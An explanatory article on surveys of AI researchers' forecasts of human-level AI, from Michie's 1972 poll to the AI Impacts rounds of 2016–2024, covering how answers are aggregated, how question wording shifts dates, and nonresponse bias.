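# Surveys of AI researchers' expectations about progress, and whether those expectations predict action

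## What researchers are asked and what their answers could predict

In surveys, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers predict what machines will be able to do, when, and how that will affect everyone else. The earliest known poll about human-level AI dates from 1972. Since then, organisers have put similar questions to conference audiences, published researchers, standing panels of experts and, since 2025, the staff of AI companies.

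If a researcher says that human-level AI will probably arrive within twenty years, a listener might infer that it probably will. The listener might also infer that she will choose her projects, employer and politics with that forecast in mind. These inferences need separate evidence, because she could act on a wrong forecast or fail to act on a correct one.

Where a researcher makes a forecast also matters. The research group AI Impacts maintains a collection of published forecasts that began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who make public statements predict earlier dates than demographically similar people who answer surveys. A forecast of twenty years given in a conference talk may therefore reflect a different opinion from the same forecast given in a survey.

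### From expectation to outcome

The researcher has stated an *expectation*, which is what a respondent thinks will happen, given as a date, a probability or a choice between options. Her *attitude* is how she evaluates something, and with the same expectation she could look forward to those twenty years or dread them. If she says she will move into safety research next year, that is an *intention*. If she tells a later survey that she has moved, that is *reported behaviour*. *Observed behaviour* is recorded independently of her answers, for example in her publications, usage logs, signature on an open letter or a company's hiring data. The *outcome* is what happens in the world, in this case whether the machines exist after twenty years.

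In the simplest model, an expectation leads to an intention, the intention leads to action, and the action contributes to an outcome. Any of these steps can fail, and there are examples of each failure among AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s.

In June 1972 ten men from machine intelligence research and neighbouring industries met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their field. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The risks the group listed included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. They then signed a joint conclusion that the field needed more time to develop, but they made no commitments, so their expectations did not lead to a stated intention to act.

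It is debatable whether the group had good reasons to wait. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued that AI would itself make the consequences of different policies easier to understand. If so, expecting AI to advance was a reason to wait. Powell calls the group's claim that it was "too early" disingenuous, because they were forecasting freely and because money was at stake. The organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, knew that a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to turn funds away from his work. In 1971 he had planned a meeting about threats, but the 1972 report gave roughly equal weight to benefits. The timing supports Powell's reading but doesn't prove it, and she leaves open how much each participant was influenced by faith in the research and how much by fear for its funding.

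Michie himself wanted to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to reconvene the group in Spetsai, Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He found neither the money nor enough willing participants, and the meetings never took place. A survey of intentions in 1973 would have recorded a sincere plan that he was unable to carry out.

Finally, researchers may act on an expectation that turns out to be wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec was writing 25 years later, so his account may exaggerate the aim. If it is accurate, McCarthy committed his career to an expectation that was not met.

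In 1963, according to Moravec, McCarthy acted on an expectation that proved wrong. In 1972, he and his colleagues did almost nothing about a set of risks they expected. Powell argues that several of those risks later materialised, but she doesn't credit the group's technical expertise for the correct predictions, because the harms came through methods it had not considered. Knowing whether an expectation is accurate doesn't help much in judging whether people will act on it, or the reverse.

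A person who doesn't act on a forecast may still have meant it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may act differently because they differ in values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. (Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) For example, a doctoral student who expects human-level AI in twenty years can change little besides her thesis topic, while the head of a laboratory who expects the same thing can do far more, so his inaction needs more explaining.

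### What counts as human-level

"Human-level AI" is too vague to forecast a date for, so survey designers have replaced it with definitions of varying strictness. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) now usually means the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the wording used in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct would not meet this definition because it needs human help, nor would a robot that folds shirts at a hundred dollars each, because human workers charge less.

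*Full automation of labour* (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Nursing can count as automatable even if hospitals keep hiring human nurses because patients prefer them. Researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years, even though the two sound nearly equivalent because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the definition requires only that automation be possible, so at least part of the gap must come from how people respond to the questions.

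### Three early instruments

Michie gave the Serbelloni participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the opening day and one for the last. The same questions went to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Michie published the results in *Nature* as *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress, and that one could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

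The main question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Respondents seem to have had five options: 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected it within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the answers as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 under the heading "Percentage". They add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people, and they give nearly the same shares as Muehlhauser's figures.

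The median answer was fifty years, which pointed to 2022. This was less optimistic than the field's reputation for early overconfidence would suggest. Marvin Minsky, another founder, had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the polled scientists placed human-level AI further off than respondents in almost every later survey up to that time, who typically said thirty to forty years. She cautions that the options were coarse, so anyone who thought thirty-five years had to round, perhaps up to fifty. Even so, only one person chose ten years or less. The famous forecasts came from a few prominent people and are a poor guide to how their colleagues would have answered a survey.

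One of Michie's other questions mixed expectation with attitude. It asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. A person who answered "substantial" may have meant that a takeover was fairly likely, or that even a small chance of one was a serious matter. The poll also gave respondents no way to express how confident they were in a date. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives almost no detail about method and doesn't make clear whether Michie ran the poll. Powell's discovery of the same questionnaire at Serbelloni does much to settle who wrote it.

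In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that launched the field. The organisers asked multiple-choice questions through a wireless voting device, including when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", wording close to that of the original workshop proposal. Müller and Bostrom obtained 123 answers to this question from the organisers, of which 23 were for a date within fifty years, 50 for more than fifty years and 50 for never.

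Taken at face value, this result is far gloomier than Michie's, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* gives two reasons for doubt, both suggested by Muehlhauser: many of the voters may have been students, and some may have read "every other aspect" to include consciousness. Another vote from the same day supports the second reason somewhat. Only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said that people would never understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, whereas 41% said that machines could never simulate all of intelligence. Many voters therefore probably took "intelligence" to include more than thinking, though the comparison is rough because the number of votes differed between the questions.

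Müller and Bostrom, then both at Oxford, wanted a questionnaire that others could repeat. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups and defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". HLMI is also used to mean a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a much higher bar. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have said what "most" meant. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continues without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000, or tick "never".

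| Group | Replies | Median year, 10% | Median year, 50% | Median year, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
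| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median for the 50% point was 2040, and it depends heavily on one group. People who attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence, a research programme committed to building broadly capable machines, gave 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040. The other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The averages also skew early because they include only people who named a year. Seven people answered "never" for the 50% point and 28 for the 90% point. The overall mean for the 50% point was 2081, later than the median because a few very distant years raise a mean but barely change a median.

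Some people declined on principle, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether sceptics like him were missing from the results, Müller and Bostrom urged 28 non-respondents by personal email to take part, and three did. The two from the group of most-cited authors gave earlier dates than that group's average. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three answers cannot rule out nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

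Respondents also estimated how likely the long-run impact was to be good or bad. On average they gave an 18% probability to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", with 24% among the general-intelligence group and 8% among the most-cited authors. The questionnaire had no question about what they were doing in response.

### Later surveys and their users

Later surveys differ mainly in who answers them. Some, like the repeated AI Impacts surveys, are sent to everyone who has published at the leading machine-learning conferences. Others, like the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, have a standing panel that answers new questions over time. The newest kind, which includes Anthropic's survey of its own staff, is for employees of AI companies and can cover their current working habits as well as their predictions about the distant future.

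People use the results for different purposes. Muehlhauser wrote his 2016 history and an earlier review of the evidence, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was deciding how to approach the risks of advanced AI. Part of his task was to judge whether past overoptimism should lead a funder to discount present forecasts. Sarma and colleagues write chiefly for United States government agencies, Congress and the national security community, and advise them to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for instead of planning around a single date. Müller and Bostrom say they set out to "gauge the perception" of experts and did not seek well-founded predictions. They still conclude that the answers are reason enough to study the impact of superintelligence (machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human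 performance in almost every domain), an argument that works only if the experts are at least roughly right.

A funder choosing between a five-year and a thirty-year research programme needs the predicted dates to be informative, and can ignore what the respondents do with their own careers. A regulator who wonders whether worried employees will slow their company down needs to know whether worry leads to action, even if the employees' dates are all wrong. Behaviour may also help to show how seriously people hold the expectations they state. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more informative inputs to a forecast because investors lose money if they are wrong. Survey respondents risk nothing by giving a date, but a researcher who leaves a secure post because she expects HLMI by 2040 takes a risk more like an investor's.

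## How answers become a forecast date

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. It calculated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 from the 2023 answers. Each respondent typed three numbers into a form, and the organisers turned more than a thousand of these triples into one year. Respondents never saw that date or the curve used to calculate it. Some of the organisers' choices in calculating the date barely affect it, while others move it by decades.

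### Three numbers from each respondent

For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and did not mention risk, so that people who worry about AI would have no special reason to reply.

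The organisers also tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. In total, 2,778 people (15%) responded. The results could be inaccurate if the other 85% think differently.

The full questionnaire is far too long for one sitting, so the survey software gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. The HLMI question has 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question has 774. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so these counts are not low because people skipped the questions. Random assignment also lets the organisers test the effect of wording. Two large random groups should hold much the same range of opinions, so if they answer different versions of a question very differently,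 the wording is responsible.

The most important variation is in the format of the date questions. Half of the respondents got *fixed-probability* questions throughout the survey, and estimated in how many years there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the milestone is feasible. The other half got *fixed-year* questions, and estimated the chance that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, because of a mistake in an earlier round that the organisers have kept for consistency.

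The organisers then cleaned the raw answers. Some people had typed a calendar year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, such as "10", and the organisers converted these. They also removed answers from 196 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. They recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years.

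### Fitting a curve to the numbers

Some respondents give three years and others give three probabilities, so their answers can't be averaged directly. The organisers therefore estimate a cumulative distribution function for each respondent. This curve gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived within *t* years, for any *t*.

They draw these curves from a family called the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*:

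$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

The scale stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period, and the shape controls how the rise is spread over that period. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. For each respondent, a program finds the *k* and *θ* that minimise the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers.

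Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent a respondent's belief that there is a one in five chance HLMI will never exist. The fitted curve for that respondent will instead approach 100% very slowly.

Two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but in general they can't match three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published, shows how badly this can go. One respondent put the chance of a milestone at 90% within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Squared error hardly registers the discrepancy, because 90% and 99.98% are only ten percentage points apart. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

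$$L=-\sum_i\left[p_i\log\hat p_i+(1-p_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\right]$$

Here *p* is the respondent's probability and *p̂* is the curve's. The log loss grows steeply when *p̂* is close to 0 or 1 and *p* is not. He informally estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined.

The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used a different loss function, tried other families of distribution, or built flexible curves that pass through all three points. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the combined forecast. The gamma distribution misrepresents some individuals' answers, but it can't explain the large differences between published dates.

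### Averaging the curves

For each future year, AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities for that year. The headline date is the year in which this average, called the aggregate forecast, reaches 50%. That date usually differs from the year a typical respondent would name.

Suppose only three people answered, and their answers fit gamma curves of shape 2 with scales θ of 11.9, 17.9 and 119.2 years. For this shape, the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ).

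| Invented respondent | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6, 20, 46 | 71.6% | 82.7% |
| Tom | 10, 30, 70 | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Ruth | 63, 200, 464 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Average | | 41.4% | 49.8% |

The median of the three individual 50% dates is Tom's, at 30 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% only after a little more than 38 years. Three probabilities that average 50% must add up to 150 percentage points. Ruth's probability is only 4% after 38 years, so Ines's and Tom's must add up to about 146 points, which happens only once both are well above 50%.

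Ruth's answers delay the date, but how extreme they are makes little difference. If her 50% year were 2,000 years away instead of 200, the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 40 years, while the plain average of the three 50% years would jump from 83 to 683. This is why the forecast date comes from averaging the curves rather than the years. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years because a few people said "never".

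An early outlier has the opposite effect. If the three 50% years were 5, 30 and 40, with curves of the same shape, the median would still be 30, but the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 20 years. The real HLMI answers look more like this example. Adamczewski's tables show that respondents who got fixed-probability questions gave a median answer of 20 years for a 50% chance, while the averaged curve for that format reaches 50% after 17. In the fixed-year format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 40 years, while the averaged curve reaches 50% after 34.

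The 2047 date that Sarma and colleagues report as a "median estimate" is the median of the averaged curve. It doesn't mean that half of the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one. The same is true of the FAOL dates.

Another way to combine forecasts is to take the median probability in each year instead of the average. For Ines, Tom and Ruth, the median is Tom's curve, which reaches 90% after 70 years. The averaged curve takes about 290 years, because it can't reach 90% until Ruth is 70% sure. The median ignores how late the minority's forecasts are, whereas the average takes them into account and so has a very long tail. In Adamczewski's calculation, the averaged FAOL curve for 2023 doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

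Adamczewski uses the median, but says he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

Forecasting specialists often recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, their ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second forecaster lowers her answer to 0.1%, a tenth of her earlier figure, the ordinary average falls only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This method fails when anyone is completely certain, because a single 0% or 100% then decides the result, and many respondents entered those numbers. Adamczewski therefore capped the extreme answers, and found that the ordinary average behaves roughly as if nobody could be less than 10% or more than 90% sure. He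 thinks this is too severe, since the survey itself asks about the 10% and 90% points.

None of these methods shows how much the respondents disagree. In the fixed-probability format, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years. The narrow band around the averaged curve in the published graphs measures how much the average might change with a different random sample, so surveying more people narrows it even if they disagree just as much. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole graph. Respondents don't seem fully aware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

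### The four rounds

The method has changed little since 2016, though the mailing list has grown. In each round, the "50% date" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Round | Invited | Response rate | Number analysed | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Recent authors at two conferences | Above 15% | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors at the same two conferences | 17% | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
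| 2023 | 18,459 authors at six venues | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 authors at six venues | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two conferences are NeurIPS and ICML, the best known in machine learning. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first gave that round's HLMI date as 2059. Grace and colleagues later revised it to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning, and both figures still circulate. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results under the same title as the preprint and kept the date of 2047.

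Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year, but six years had passed, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37. It then fell to 24 years in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the organisers collected the answers in December 2024. The forecast of 2042 was therefore 21 months old when it appeared, and it does not reflect anything that happened in AI during 2025 or 2026. Portfolio also reports that 2,052 people replied and that the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

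The largest change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The new mailing list doesn't seem to explain the change, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

The same respondents changed their minds much less about concrete tasks. Both rounds asked about 32 specific achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a song that passes for a hit artist's. The 50% dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers estimated the date for HLMI by adding up the remaining tasks, it would be hard to explain a 13-year shift with changes this small. They may have revised their view of the hardest tasks, or of how quickly progress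 would continue beyond the ones on the list. The distant dates may also reflect a general impression of the field, which a dramatic year can easily change.

### Years or probabilities

In 2023, the averaged curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for respondents given fixed-probability questions and after 34 years for those given fixed-year questions. The first format alone would have produced a forecast of 2040, and the second 2057. AI Impacts gives the two equal weight and arrives at 2047.

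The same pattern appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. In the fixed-probability group, the median respondent said HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. In the fixed-year group, the median respondent gave it a 30% chance over the same period.

The way a question is asked also changes forecasts about specific jobs. When asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson by then. Among respondents asked instead to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Shop work is easy to picture, so vagueness about what "human-level" means can't be the main cause of the difference.

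Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and they don't explain the difference. One guess is that the fixed-probability format implies the milestone will be reached. Respondents must say when it will be 90% likely, so doubters have to name a year anyway or write in "never". In the fixed-year format, they can just enter a low probability. But this would not explain why people who expect the milestone fairly soon also seem to be affected.

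Question format affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed-probability questions in 2012 and 2013, a format that tends to give earlier dates, and their overall median was 2040. A survey that used fixed-year questions could give a date decades later even if its respondents held the same opinions.

Comparisons between AI Impacts' rounds are safer, because each round mixes the formats in the same way. The fall between 2022 and 2023 is also too large for the format to explain, because even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

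Probabilities of rare or extreme events may be even more fragile. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the questionnaire included examples of low-probability events. AI researchers are probably more comfortable with numbers than the average graduate, but it would be surprising if they were immune to this effect.

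### Tasks and occupations

The forecast date depends more on whether respondents are asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL) than on any other choice of wording. The 50% date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022, 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

These gaps are strange because, if occupations are bundles of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI or very soon after it. Both definitions cover "feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude jobs such as jury service in which being human is the point. Random assignment rules out the explanation that more cautious people happened to answer the FAOL question.

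Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several candidates.

The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. People answering the FAOL question might therefore allow for wars, pandemics or economic collapse, but this can't explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. In the fixed-year format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years but gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption serious enough to stop AI research at about 80%.

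The two questions also differ in what precedes them. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. They therefore reach the main question with a hard case in mind, and FAOL can't happen until that occupation is automated. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such reminder, although "every task" is just as demanding. The most common hard cases were in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Respondents work in computing themselves, so they may be especially aware of its difficulties.

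Finally, respondents may misread the questions. From their trials of the questionnaire, Grace and colleagues think that some respondents imagine physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their staff. Adamczewski's analysis gives this some support. He found that one large group of respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near zero and another put it near 100%, while the HLMI answers show no such split. If respondents understood the FAOL question in two different ways, their answers would probably split like this, but a real disagreement about how hard the last occupations are to automate could also explain it.

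A survey could help separate these explanations by asking the FAOL question without the preliminary occupations, or with the instruction about disruption added. The preliminary occupations and the misreadings seem more likely to me than disruption. They could easily work together, since someone who has just pictured a surgeon is thinking about hands and hospitals as well as knowledge.

Researchers give substantially different dates for human-level AI when it is described in two nearly equivalent ways. It seems likely that many respondents have no settled date and work one out only when surveyed, from whatever the question brings to mind. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". The direction of change is firmer than the dates themselves, since the forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL have moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

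Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as versions of one and pooling the answers with equal weight. Using the 2023 data, his flexible curves and the median, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, and their chances for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60% across the middle half. He would prefer that people quote the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year.

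If the FAOL dates are late because people misread the question, pooling carries that error into the combined date. The pooled date of 2073 is also decades away from the answer to either question. Adamczewski replies in effect that AI Impacts already merges fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also disagree with each other. He is right that it's inconsistent to merge one pair and keep the other apart.

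Adamczewski also has a practical reason. When a survey publishes two dates, readers choose between them. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2024 preprint and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most people who hear about the survey hear only the earlier HLMI date and never learn that a similar question gave a date 69 years later.

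### Asking the same people again

The AI Impacts rounds mostly reach different people each time, so they can't show whether individuals answer consistently. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), partly addressed this because some of its 296 respondents had already answered the 2016 survey. The respondents had presented work at NeurIPS or ICML.

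The overall forecast for human-level AI in 2019 did not differ significantly from the one in 2016, but respondents expected many narrower milestones sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the distant dates moved a long way while the dates for narrower milestones hardly moved. This is another sign that the two kinds of forecast are only loosely connected.

The overall forecast can stay the same even when individuals change their answers. If Ines changed her 50% year from 20 to 30 and Tom changed his from 30 to 20, the averaged curve would not change. Following individuals avoids this problem, but the people who had also answered in 2016 were only part of a sample of 296, so only a large shift would stand out from chance.

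The definition had also changed. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 definition covered every task. The newer definition is easier to meet, so it should produce an earlier date. If the date stayed the same, respondents may have become a little more cautious. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own because of this difference.

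In 2022 AI Impacts set up a cleaner test by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and giving them the same questions as before, instead of a new random selection. Since the person and the wording stayed the same, any difference in the answers would have to come from a change of mind or from the ordinary inconsistency of someone guessing the same distant date twice.

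## How the answer changes with who is asked

Asking the same people again can show whether they are consistent, but not the views of researchers who ignored the invitation or never received one.

AI Impacts drew the participants for its 2023 survey from a list, or *sampling frame*, of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues. Engineers who train models at AI companies but publish nothing are not on that list, so the survey would have missed their opinions even if everyone invited had replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six venues include none of the conferences devoted to AI ethics.

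Surveying a different group of experts doesn't always change the answer much. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked roboticists and specialists from many parts of AI nearly the same question about high-level machine intelligence that AI Impacts had asked machine-learning authors. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median date was four years later among his AI experts than among the machine-learning authors, and eight years later among his roboticists. Changes in wording have moved the date much further.

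### A low response rate and the median

Nonresponse bias is hard to study in real data because nobody knows what the missing people would have said, so an invented population helps. Suppose half of 10,000 researchers would name a date for HLMI between 2030 and 2050, spread evenly over those years, and the other half would name a later one. The true median is then 2050.

| Reply rate, early half | Reply rate, late half | Replies | Median of the replies |
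|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 1,500 | 2050 |
| 18% | 12% | 1,500 | 2047 |
| 12% | 8% | 1,000 | 2047 |
| 22.5% | 7.5% | 1,500 | 2043 |
| 100% | 80% | 9,000 | 2048 |

If 18% of the early half and 12% of the late half reply, there are 900 replies from the early half and 600 from the late half. The middle reply is roughly the 750th, which falls five-sixths of the way through the early half's dates, in about 2047. That date stays the same if the overall response rate falls from 15% to 10%, as long as the early half remains one and a half times as likely to reply.

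A high response rate limits how lopsided the replies can be. If 90% of people reply, the early half can be at most 1.25 times as likely to reply as the late half. At 15% there is no such limit, so all 1,500 replies could come from the early half, and the median would then be 2040 or earlier.

A median moves less when many people give the same answer. If everyone from the 40th to the 60th percentile says "5%", the median stays at 5% unless the mix of respondents changes a lot. The share of respondents who hold a view, however, changes whenever people with that view become more or less likely to reply than others. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If the reported share were 40%, and people with that view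 were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 18%.

### Whether AI Impacts' respondents are unusually worried

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 questions after reading them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

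Loaded questions distort the answers of people who take part, and they can also distort the sample by leading sceptics to refuse. Dietterich declined to take part because he disliked the questions, much as Hubert Dreyfus had a decade earlier. If many sceptics did the same, the published risk figures would be too high.

The organisers first compared respondents with non-respondents using public information. For the 2016 survey they collected details of 406 respondents and 399 authors who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. The 2023 differences were larger. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a figure of 69% for authors with more than 1,000 citations, which supports Mitchell's guess that junior people,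 who have less email to answer, reply more readily. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers about immigration, also found that respondents had fewer influential publications than non-respondents and more often worked in universities.

These gaps are roughly as large as the one between 18% and 12% in the table, and they would matter only if the groups also disagreed strongly. They don't all bias the results in the same direction. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their absence makes the results less alarming. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. The weakness of this approach is that researchers' citation counts don't indicate whether they find talk of extinction ridiculous.

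It is harder to check whether people's opinions affected their decision to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts found that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who began answering, 95% reached the last page. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers were roughly a tenth of respondents at most.

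She also looked at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the full sample. People who have thought little about a topic are unlikely to have joined a survey because of it, so this is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure.

The evidence about committed sceptics is weaker. Someone like Dietterich, who has thought about the subject a lot, is missing from the sample altogether. Grace inferred from a tiny informal poll that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high. If it is right, these people make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have put the risk below 5%, and the respondents fairly represent everybody else, the true median is the respondents' 45th percentile. AI Impacts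 reports that this is still 5% for at least one of its extinction questions.

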